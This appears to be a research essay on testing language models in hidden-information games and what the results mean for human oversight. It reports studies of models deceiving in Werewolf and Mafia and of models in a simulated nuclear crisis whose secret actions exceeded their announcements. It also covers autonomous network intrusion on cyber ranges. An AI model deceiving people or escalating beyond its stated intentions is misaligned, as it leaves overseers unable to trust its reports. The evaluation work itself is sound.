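GPT-5.3 had no special poker software, but it did about as well against GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot, a program built for poker that won the 2018 computer poker championship. GPT-5.3 lost by 16 big blinds per 100 hands, and Slumbot lost by 19.4 in 2022. This comparison assumes that GTO Wizard AI had not become much stronger since 2022.

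Some of the losses came from basic errors. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. Provost and colleagues saw this kind of error in every language model they tested.

The models also randomized too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet, it raised only with its very best hands and called with most of the rest, so an observant opponent would know that a raise meant a strong hand and could fold. Provost and colleagues found that the models looked for the best action with the hand they held, without considering what they would do with other hands. In Kuhn's three-card game, a player who thinks this way would have no reason to bluff in the right proportion to its strong bets.

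Like the defender who keeps to the equilibrium mix in the flank game, GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit the models' predictability. The models could lose much more to an opponent who studied them, as Slumbot did against a program built to exploit it.

### Lying in conversation

Poker players in these tests could mislead only through their bets, whereas Werewolf players can mislead through what they say. A few players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes on whom to expel. The villagers win by expelling all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers. Mafia is nearly the same game under another name.

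In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle were adding Werewolf and poker to Game Arena, a public competition for AI models that had started with chess. Models play as both werewolves and villagers, so a high rank requires some skill at deceiving and at detecting deception. But the ranking doesn't show which of the two a model is good at.

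In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure deception and its detection separately. Their games had four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who could check one player's role each night and a doctor who could protect one player. After each statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was deceptive. Their summary reports 7,320 statements from 100 games. Werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 per cent of turns, and the other players' judgements were right only 52 per cent of the time.

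Other figures in the paper don't match that summary. The breakdown by role covers only 324 statements, or about ten games at the reported average of 32.4 statements per game.

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Average suspicion from other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 48% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 61% |

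Here werewolves called 76 per cent of their own statements deceptive, rather than 31 per cent. Villagers, who had no secret role to protect, did so almost as often. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. The labels are therefore a poor measure of lying.

They also make it hard to judge how well the models detected lies. Speakers labelled about 73 per cent of all statements in this breakdown as deceptive, so a player who called every statement deceptive would have been right that often. According to the summary, when players flagged a statement, the speaker had labelled it deceptive in 71 to 73 per cent of cases, which is no better than flagging everything.

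The suspicion scores are more informative, because the game fixes each player's role. The seer and the doctor, who were on the villagers' side, drew more suspicion than the werewolves. Werewolves won 70 per cent of the games, villagers won 10 per cent, and the rest had no winner. The models were apparently bad at identifying werewolves, but that doesn't mean the werewolves lied well.

After each public statement in a game of Mafia, *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) copies every surviving player's conversation and uses the copy to ask that player about the others' roles. The questions and answers never enter the real game, so they can't influence it, and the software has the true roles for comparison. Researchers can also replace one statement and replay the game from there. Deception requires that someone end up with a false belief, so this approach comes closer to testing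 it than relying on what speakers say about their own honesty.

According to Joshi, however, asking the same MafiaScope question again with the conversation unchanged produced a different answer 34.8 per cent of the time. A single answer may therefore be a poor record of what a model believes, and the same could be true of the probabilities in Regent Chess.

### Do the rankings agree?

Early results suggested that the same models lead in games with and without hidden information. OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's first chess exhibition in 2025, as Chessdom reported. It also won a five-day poker tournament between nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. In February 2026, Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf.

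A comparison of more models shows a less clear pattern. The table combines chess ratings from chessbenchllm with poker results from Provost and colleagues for eight models that appear in both. It uses each model's highest-rated chess setting.

| Model | Chess rating | Chess games | Poker result per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 18 | −30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1963 | 51 | −30.1 |
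| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1174 | 5 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1148 | 30 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1010 | 17 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 | 48 | −39.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 204 | −136.2 |
| GPT-4o | −53 | 211 | −64.9 |

Across all eight models, the rank correlation between chess and poker results is 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The three worst at chess are also the three worst at poker. Among the other five, the correlation is −0.7, so the better chess players tended to do worse at poker. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the poker results for the two Claude models are particularly uncertain.

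GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show the clearest reversal between chess and poker. Gemini's chess rating is about 1,000 points higher, which would normally mean winning almost every game, but it lost 13 more big blinds per 100 hands at poker. The two were almost level in Werewolf. In April, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 had taken first place on Game Arena's leaderboard, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

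Chess scores can identify language models that are very weak at hidden-information games, but they are little help in ranking the strong ones. Hidden information may not be the main reason, because poker and Werewolf differ from chess in many other ways, and some models may have seen far more chess than others in training. The poker and chess tests also used different reasoning settings for some models, and changing the setting can move a chess rating by more than 1,000 points.

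## How to build a stricter test of strategic play

A stricter test than comparing chess scores with poker scores would use one game and change only what the players can see. Past failures suggest several more rules.

### Change only what is hidden

In invisible chess, introduced in 1999, the experimenter could vary the amount of hidden information by choosing how many pieces to hide. But it is easy to change something else by accident. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested language models on endgames in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. One version restricted what the models could see but also gave them different instructions.

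The researchers then ran a follow-up in which both versions of the test had matching instructions. Two models won 48.3 and 39.7 per cent of their games with board updates and commands for looking up the position, and 41.7 and 38.1 per cent without them. In the original restricted version, they had won 20.0 and 9.5 per cent from the same positions. Much of the drop in wins that seemed to come from having less information may therefore have come from the instructions. The comparison is rough because the researchers had chosen these positions based on the earlier results.

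It also helps to test several amounts of hidden information, because the results can depend on the amount. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) varied the thickness of the fog in one game and compared an ordinary learning program with one that inferred its opponent's subgoals. Once the ordinary program had an estimate of the opponent's position, inferring subgoals added little in thin fog but still gave a lead of about 0.6 goals in thick fog.

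One end of the scale should be a matched game with nothing hidden. More than half of the drop in usable answers in long games of Regent Chess also occurred in Joshi's control games of ordinary chess. Without those control games, readers might have attributed the whole drop to hidden information.

An experimenter can hide or reveal the opponent's strategy in the same way. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had language models play card games against fixed programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. In five games, the researchers could calculate the best possible reply, so they scored the models from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description and 0.81 without it. (Scores slightly above 1 are due to luck.) GPT-5.4 could therefore work out a nearly perfect reply to a strategy it knew, and it scored lower without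 the description because it didn't know the opponent's strategy.

### Record beliefs, moves and results separately

A model in Regent Chess once won by capturing a piece that it had given no chance of being the Regent, so a win is poor evidence of a correct belief. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, sets four conditions for testing beliefs during play:

- Evidence about the hidden fact builds up over the game.
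- The fact is already settled when the player states a belief about it.
- The software records the fact independently of anything the player reports.
- The fact can change, so the player can't simply remember how the game began.

In this follow-up, Joshi asked for the move and the belief in separate requests, which made it possible to check whether they agreed.

The answer format also affects the results. Early in the game, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers 90.4 per cent of the time when asked to name a few candidates, but 24.6 per cent of the time when it had to list every remaining enemy piece with a probability. The unusable answers usually included pieces that were no longer on the board or left out ones that were. Giving the model a list of the remaining pieces helped, but its probabilities then depended on the order of the list.

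Joshi also reran the original test on new games, and the model's Brier score was again worse than a uniform guess, by 0.053. Rebuilding the test's software and settings reduced the gap by 0.043 on the same day, with the same named model. With the rebuilt test, a Gemini 3.7 model did slightly better than a uniform guess. A result like "one right in 62" therefore depends on both the model and how it is tested.

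Researchers also need to keep the models' raw answers. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports errors that its researchers found in the first release of their benchmark. When the software could not read a model's answer, it recorded a default as the model's choice. It also compared some choices with the wrong equilibrium.

Which agent wins can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which covers 1.33 million games of a card game with hidden hands, one agent won the most games and a different one beat the most opponents. Some agents won heavily against weak players, while others narrowly beat everyone. Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see the results.

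### Show that the task can be done

A low score means little if no player could have done better. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. The original researchers then limited their analysis to five pairs or fewer, and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. Their main finding may still hold, but the impossible puzzles were not evidence for it.

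A reference player prevents this mistake. In Regent Chess, none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, so the model's failure to find the Regent is weak evidence against the model. Shadarevian and colleagues had a much better reference. They solved 27 of their games exactly and had models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal.

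A model that breaks even with an equilibrium player can still be easy to exploit. In the game with two flanks and one guard, an attacker who always struck A also broke even with an equilibrium defender. The leading models were somewhat predictable too, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal by exploiting this predictability, but they let the opponent exploit just one decision at a time.

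### Use unfamiliar rules

Language models have probably read a great deal about chess and poker, so they may repeat good moves without working them out. Shadarevian and colleagues avoid this with a program that generates new betting games. In one of them, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an opposing card, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip. But new rules don't remove every advantage of past reading. *Age of LLM* (2026), which tests language models under fog of war, acknowledges that a capable model could still apply general lessons from other games.

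Memorisation may matter less than people expect, at least in simple games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways, and the models played almost as well as before. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the game in its reasoning, although other models may have recognised it without naming it. The result may not extend to chess, because good play there can't be worked out from the rules as it can in tic-tac-toe.

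### Exploitability, exactly

Opponents that never adapt can miss serious weaknesses, as the attacks on Go programs showed. Exploitability measures how serious they are. Suppose two players' gains and losses always add up to zero. Let u(s, t) be the first player's average result when the first player uses strategy s and the second uses t. The value of the game is the most that the first player can guarantee:

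v = max<sub>s</sub> min<sub>t</sub> u(s, t)

The exploitability of a strategy s is the gap between this value and its result against the best reply:

exploitability of s = v − min<sub>t</sub> u(s, t)

For the second player, the exploitability of t is max<sub>s</sub> u(s, t) − v. A program that plays both sides has an exploitability equal to the average of the two, and v cancels out:

exploitability of (s, t) = [max<sub>s′</sub> u(s′, t) − min<sub>t′</sub> u(s, t′)] / 2

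For example, a program might always strike A as the attacker and always guard A as the defender. The best attacker gains 0.5 against it, and the best defender holds it to 0, so its exploitability is (0.5 − 0) / 2 = 0.25. This calculation doesn't require knowing the game's value, which is 1/3.

An exact calculation requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Rudolph and colleagues did exact calculations for a version of dark Hex, in which players place stones on a board without seeing their opponent's. The board has only nine cells, yet the game has 29 billion states and 27 million information sets. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same nine-cell version because the calculation would take too long on a larger board.

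For larger games, researchers can freeze a program and train an opponent to beat it. The program's exploitability is at least the opponent's average winnings minus the value of the game, because the best possible opponent would win at least as much. If the players swap sides equally often, the value is zero, so exploitability is at least the opponent's average winnings.

Timbers and colleagues tested how close such a bound comes to the true value, using a simplified form of Texas hold'em and three poor strategies for which they could calculate that value. They compared a trained exploiter with local best response, a simple search designed for poker. The figures are in big blinds per game, added over both seats.

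| Strategy | Best possible reply | Trained exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Play at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each exploiter missed about a third of the possible winnings against a strategy that the other exploited almost fully. A tester should therefore try several exploiters against each strategy and report the highest winnings.

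A failed attack is even weaker evidence. Timbers and colleagues could train an exploiter to beat an early version of their chess program but not later versions. They think the exploiter never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Yet the stronger settings of Stockfish could beat the finished program, so the exploiter's failure did not show that the program was unbeatable.

Exploitability is also a poor measure of ordinary strength at chess. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong program beaten by one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also reporting how much training the exploiter needed.

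The same method works on language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times as large. The smaller model steadily learned to take more of the rewards in a negotiation game. GPT-OSS-120B was on its low reasoning setting and might have resisted better on a higher one.

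### How many games are enough?

A small advantage takes many games to detect. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a formula for the number of trials needed to tell one success rate from another. With a two-sided test at 5 per cent significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it becomes

n = [(1.96 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)]²

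Here p<sub>0</sub> is the win rate if the players are equal and p<sub>1</sub> is the rate the tester wants to detect. If p<sub>0</sub> is 50 per cent and p<sub>1</sub> is 55 per cent, the two terms in the numerator are 0.98 and 0.42. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives about 28, and squaring that gives about 780, the number of games needed.

| Stronger player's true win rate | Decisive games needed |
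|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 50 |
| 80% | About 20 |

Draws don't count towards these totals, so if half the games are drawn, a match needs twice as many games. The formula also assumes that the games are independent, which they aren't if a player learns from earlier ones.

The Monash researchers used 500 decisive games for each pairing in invisible chess. That gave them only about a 61 per cent chance of detecting a player who wins 55 per cent of such games, although it was plenty for the large effects they found.

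A matched control increases the number of games the test needs. To detect that hiding pieces raises a player's win rate from 50 to 55 per cent, the tester needs about 1,565 decisive games with the pieces hidden and as many with them visible. Swapping seats and replaying the same deal, as Shadarevian and colleagues did, can reduce that number by removing some of the luck.

### InfoChess

InfoChess, which Murphy presented at a workshop in May 2026, follows several of these rules. In most chess variants, a move can gain both material and information, so it is hard to tell why a player made it. InfoChess has no captures, and players score only for knowing where the enemy king is. (It is unrelated to Info-Chess, a Naval Postgraduate School game in which players buy a mix of visible and invisible pieces.)

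Each king starts on one of four squares on its back row, chosen at random. Every piece moves one square in any direction and reveals the squares around it. Rooks and bishops also reveal squares along their usual chess lines, but enemy pawns block the view. After moving a piece and the king, a player estimates how likely the enemy king is to be on each square, and their score is the probability they gave to its true square.

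A player who simply tries to see as much as possible stops gaining after 10 to 15 of the 25 turns, which leaves time for both searching and hiding.

Murphy compared five simple agents and a trained one.

| Agent | Ordinary pieces | King | Belief about the enemy king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Move at random | Moves at random | Equal chance on every unseen square |
| VisMax | Reveal the most new squares | Moves at random | Equal chance on every unseen square |
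| BeliefMax | Reveal the most information | Moves at random | Learned |
| HidingVisMax | Reveal the most new squares | Goes where the enemy is least likely to see it | Equal chance on every unseen square |
| HidingBeliefMax | Reveal the most information | Goes where the enemy is least likely to see it | Learned |
| Trained agent | Learned | Learned | Learned |

BeliefMax chooses the move with the largest expected fall in entropy. Suppose the king is equally likely to be on any of eight squares, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and a move would reveal four of them. Half the time the player finds the king and the uncertainty falls to zero. Otherwise four squares remain, or 2 bits. The average afterwards is 1 bit, so the move is worth 2 bits. VisMax would count every newly revealed square equally, even one where the king could not be.

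Among the simple agents, learned beliefs raised an agent's own score and hiding lowered its opponent's, so HidingBeliefMax was the strongest of the five. Murphy then trained the last agent over 45,000 rounds of ten games each, 30 per cent of them against itself and the rest against the simple agents. It beat all five, but BeliefMax, which doesn't hide its king, was harder to beat than HidingBeliefMax. The ranking of the simple agents therefore depended on the opponent, which a test without a trained opponent would not have shown.

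The trained agent gained its advantage over BeliefMax in the first few turns, and over HidingBeliefMax later in the game. That fits Murphy's guess that the agent had learned to exploit predictable hiding.

On each turn, Murphy tracks entropy, oracle cross entropy (the average surprise at the king's true square) and observer cross entropy (the average surprise at what the player sees). The player sees either the king on some square or no king.

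The last two can differ greatly. Suppose a player thinks the king is equally likely to be on either of two unseen squares, but the opponent always uses the first. Revealing the king would cause 1 bit of surprise. But if the player never looks at either square, they expect to see no king, so the observer measure is zero. The observer measure can therefore miss a false belief, but it has the advantage of depending only on what the player can see.

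The observer measure showed little among the weaker agents, but it showed a mismatch late in games against the trained agent. That agent's unexpected king moves are some evidence of deception, but the belief model had learned only from games between Random and VisMax, so any unfamiliar style might have made its predictions less accurate.

InfoChess's scoring rule is a flawed test of belief because it rewards false confidence. If a player thinks the king is 60 per cent likely to be on one square and 40 per cent likely to be on another, reporting those probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while putting everything on the first square averages 0.6. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but Murphy chose InfoChess's rule so that people could name one square instead of filling in the whole board.

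The game also has no useful version without hidden information, because players who could see both kings would score 100 per cent every turn. Murphy did not train an opponent against a frozen copy of the trained agent, so nobody knows how exploitable the agent is.

### Objections

Developers could train a system on InfoChess or any other published variant, and a high score would then show only that training works. In *Alpha-Kitten*, for example, agents trained on a card game beat two language models that saw the same information. Testing on newly generated games is a good defence. Shadarevian and colleagues used scores from their first 50 games to predict how models would rank on ten new ones, and the rank correlation was 0.96. It was 0.95 for six games of other kinds, including a board game and a negotiation. The agreement remained strong after they allowed for the models' standing on LMArena,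 a ranking of chatbots, so general ability did not explain it. A developer could still train on thousands of games from the same generator, so testers would need to keep changing the generator too.

Equilibrium is also a poor standard in many games. With three or more players, someone who plays their part of an equilibrium can still lose heavily if two others change their play together. When players share interests, there may be several equilibria and no way to know which one a partner has in mind. For example, two drivers approaching each other could both keep left or both keep right.

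Trained opponents remain useful in both cases. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained them against a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game for several players. They won about 1 unit a round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones, so the program had become harder to exploit. In the negotiation game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, an opponent trained against agents that reciprocated cooperation ended up cooperating. In such a game, a tester should report how well both sides did, since one side's gain is no longer the other's loss.

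The hardest objection is that a benchmark for deception can also be used to train models to deceive, because any test that scores games automatically can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Murphy's trained agent was rewarded for the difference between the two players' scores, so it gained as much from its opponent's mistakes as from its own accurate beliefs. Board games probably add little risk, because poker has made similar training possible for decades. The risk is larger for games played in conversation, where a model would practise lying to people in ordinary language. Developers could use those games only for testing, but outsiders would struggle to check that they had done so.

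## What game results imply for human oversight of high-stakes systems

People draw opposite lessons from these games. Some see strong systems fail suddenly when an opponent hides something or targets a weakness, and conclude that no AI should act alone where mistakes could cause serious harm. Others note that Obscuro and Ataraxos beat the best human players at games with hidden pieces, and conclude that such systems could help people decide under uncertainty. Both arguments apply results from games to settings such as computer networks and military headquarters, so both depend on what the games have in common with those settings.

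### From a game to a deployment

| Feature of the games | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Hidden facts | Yes, and there are usually more of them |
| An opponent who adapts and misleads | Yes, wherever someone gains from the system's mistakes |
| Fixed rules | No; an attacker may do something nobody modelled |
| A known payoff | Rarely; people disagree about what an outage or a concession costs |
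| An exact simulator | Rarely, though engineers can copy a computer network fairly well |
| Millions of practice games | Only where a simulator exists |

The hopeful argument depends on the last four rows. Ataraxos became superhuman by practising in an exact simulator with a clear definition of winning, and few real decisions offer either. The warning depends on fewer assumptions, because a system that misjudges hidden facts in a tidy game is unlikely to improve when the rules become vague. But another system may not share a weakness found in one cheap language model, and the people a system would replace also make mistakes under uncertainty.

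There is little direct evidence that skill at hidden-information games carries over to work outside them. MIT News says that Ataraxos could "one day" help decision-makers, but this is still only a hope. Using AI as a training opponent is more practical. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which people from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russian team. The AI kept effective pressure on the human players. That makes it useful for training, where a bad move does little harm, but doesn't show that anyone should let it make real decisions.

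*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, is right to advise testing a system under the conditions in which it will operate. But it goes too far in rejecting the assumption that training in one context transfers to another, since Stockfish's network, trained on visible chess, greatly strengthened Obscuro as part of a search built for hidden pieces.

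### Acting alone above a confidence threshold

A common way to share work between a system and a person is to let the system act alone when it is confident and refer other cases to the person. Joshi notes that developers of AI agents increasingly use the model's own stated confidence to make this choice.

The right threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and referring the case costs nothing. If the system is right with probability p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

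p > L / (G + L)

If a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the system should act only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases and outputs a confidence above 90 per cent in 400 of them.

| Share of the 400 that are right | Right | Wrong | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 380 | 20 | +200 |
| 90% | 360 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 320 | 80 | −400 |
| 70% | 280 | 120 | −800 |

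A system that is right 70 per cent of the time does much worse here than one that refers every case to a human. Raising the confidence threshold to 99 per cent helps only if the system is right more often when its stated confidence is higher. In Regent Chess, only one of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 62 high-confidence captures was correct, which would score −60 even if each mistake lost only one point and each success gained one.

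Developers can correct for ordinary overconfidence. If past answers given with 95 per cent confidence were right 70 per cent of the time, the software can treat 95 per cent confidence as 70 per cent. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but an opponent has a strong incentive to create cases that differ.

Suppose the system is right in 95 per cent of ordinary cases above the threshold, but an opponent finds a trick, like the cyclic attack on KataGo, that makes it confident and wrong every time. The system still needs to be right 90 per cent of the time to break even. It starts to lose once the trick appears in more than 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, of the cases above the threshold.

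Tests on isolated questions can also mislead. Joshi found that two model configurations performed 28.4 and 41.2 percentage points worse during games than on isolated positions. In a benchmark of stated confidence that Joshi cites, five of 15 models scored worse than a calibrated random baseline. One possible cause is that the reward models developers use in training tend to give higher scores to confident answers.

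Limiting the damage a mistake can do is often safer. If people can undo a wrong action, so that it loses 1 instead of 9, the break-even point falls to 50 per cent. The system that was right in 280 of 400 cases would then gain 160 instead of losing 800, even if its calibration did not improve.

### Networks that don't fight back

Cybersecurity involves hidden information and opponents, and engineers can build realistic practice networks called cyber ranges. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which represents the network of a fictional research company. AISI had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

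Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports counts of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

However, the range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI acknowledges this limitation, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services more easily than intended. On the other hand, AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

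The models can clearly find a way through a strong network that doesn't react. They may also be able to do so against an alert defender, but this test can't show whether they can. Fifteen hours would give such a defender a long time to notice the attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, had already called for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

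Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked the same networks with and without an AI defender. On one network, the attacker collected "flags", markers hidden on the machines. On the other two, it tried to take full control of machines.

| Network | Defender | Attacker's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags | 1 hour |
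| 30 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 18 to 21 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | Agents covering every machine | 0 flags | 1 hour |
| Company network | None | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 11 min |
| Company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines | 12 h 9 min |
| Company network | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | 16 machines | About 48 h over several sessions |
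| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 machines | 6 h 53 min |

Several details weaken the defenders' strong results in some rows. On the 30-machine network, the defenders reached zero by blocking all traffic, which made every server unreachable. A real company would regard that as an outage. In the two-organisation network, the defended run was much shorter than the undefended sessions combined, and two of those sessions gained only three machines each. One undefended attack on the company network also stopped at six machines, after some workstations crashed. There were few runs, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell these products.

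The company network also shows how an opponent can use a defence to attack. Claude changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory login on the monitoring system, which had recorded the new passwords. The attacker logged in to that system, read the passwords and took over the domain, the system that controls accounts across the network.

Decoys test deception more directly. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small language model a route to protected records. It stole them in all 20 trials when a real key was exposed, and in none when the key was removed. Because removing the key had already stopped the thefts, planting a fake one in its place prevented no more, but it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 trials. In a separate trial, a legitimate AI agent also picked up a fake key and lost its access, so the response to such an alarm should be reversible.

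Recognising a trap may not be enough to avoid it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents kept acting on traps after identifying them in their output. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports a weakness in automated defenders, which did significantly worse against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning, apparently in part because the attacker tended to take a route with fewer visible steps.

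### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A military crisis involves hidden intentions and a deceptive opponent, but no simulator reproduces it exactly, so researchers have to invent the rules. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

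The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew it was an accident. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
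| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from the accident rule, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games (Panda and Reddie, 2026, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

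Announcements matched actions about 70 per cent of the time overall. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once nuclear weapons were involved it often went further than it had announced, so an opponent who trusted its early record would have been badly misled.

The effect of deadlines matters most for oversight. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. A tester who had seen it only in games without a deadline would have called it cautious. In one game with a deadline, Gemini's output noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of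 the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

These games are better evidence of how unstable the models' behaviour is than of how a real crisis would go. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available, and no people played the same games for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) is better designed for comparison with people, because it gave six models and business students the same briefings and choices.

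The instability also appears under rules other than Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. If a model's advice depends on the wording, whoever writes the prompt has power over the recommendation.

### What a person can add

Chess offers mixed evidence on whether a person can usefully supervise a system that plays better than any human. After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted a form of chess in which people and programs played as teams, and *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* reports that these teams often beat machines playing alone. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner can help much less in choosing moves.

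An overseer can still help by stopping an action instead of replacing it. Suppose a machine picks the better of two options 95 per cent of the time and its overseer does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. As before, a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, while stopping an action gains and loses nothing.

| Arrangement, per 100 decisions | Right actions | Wrong actions | Stops | Result |
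|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts alone | 95 | 5 | 0 | +50 |
| The overseer's choice replaces the machine's | 80 | 20 | 0 | −100 |
| The machine acts only if the overseer agrees | 76 | 1 | 23 | +67 |

When the machine and the overseer disagree, the machine is right 19 times out of 23 (83 per cent), so the overseer should not substitute their own choice. But acting is justified only at 90 per cent or higher, so the overseer, though the weaker judge, improves the result by stopping the action. This advantage disappears if the loss from each stop exceeds about 0.74, as it might during an attack, when delay is dangerous.

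The calculation also assumes that the overseer thinks independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, undermines that. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. If the overseer in the example deferred to the machine in half of their disagreements, the result would fall from +67 to +58.5, and an overseer who always deferred would add nothing.

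Time pressure makes independent judgement harder, and the power to stop a strike is worth little to an operator who has no time to use it. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed a family. According to *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an algorithm had flagged their car, and the operator had doubts but no time to resolve them. The US Air Force, in its own review, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved, so it is unclear how much the algorithm contributed.

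Human attention also varies widely. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA staged the same attack on two organisations at once. One security team took affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes, while the other never responded. Despite the first team's quick response, the attackers reached the most sensitive systems at both organisations.

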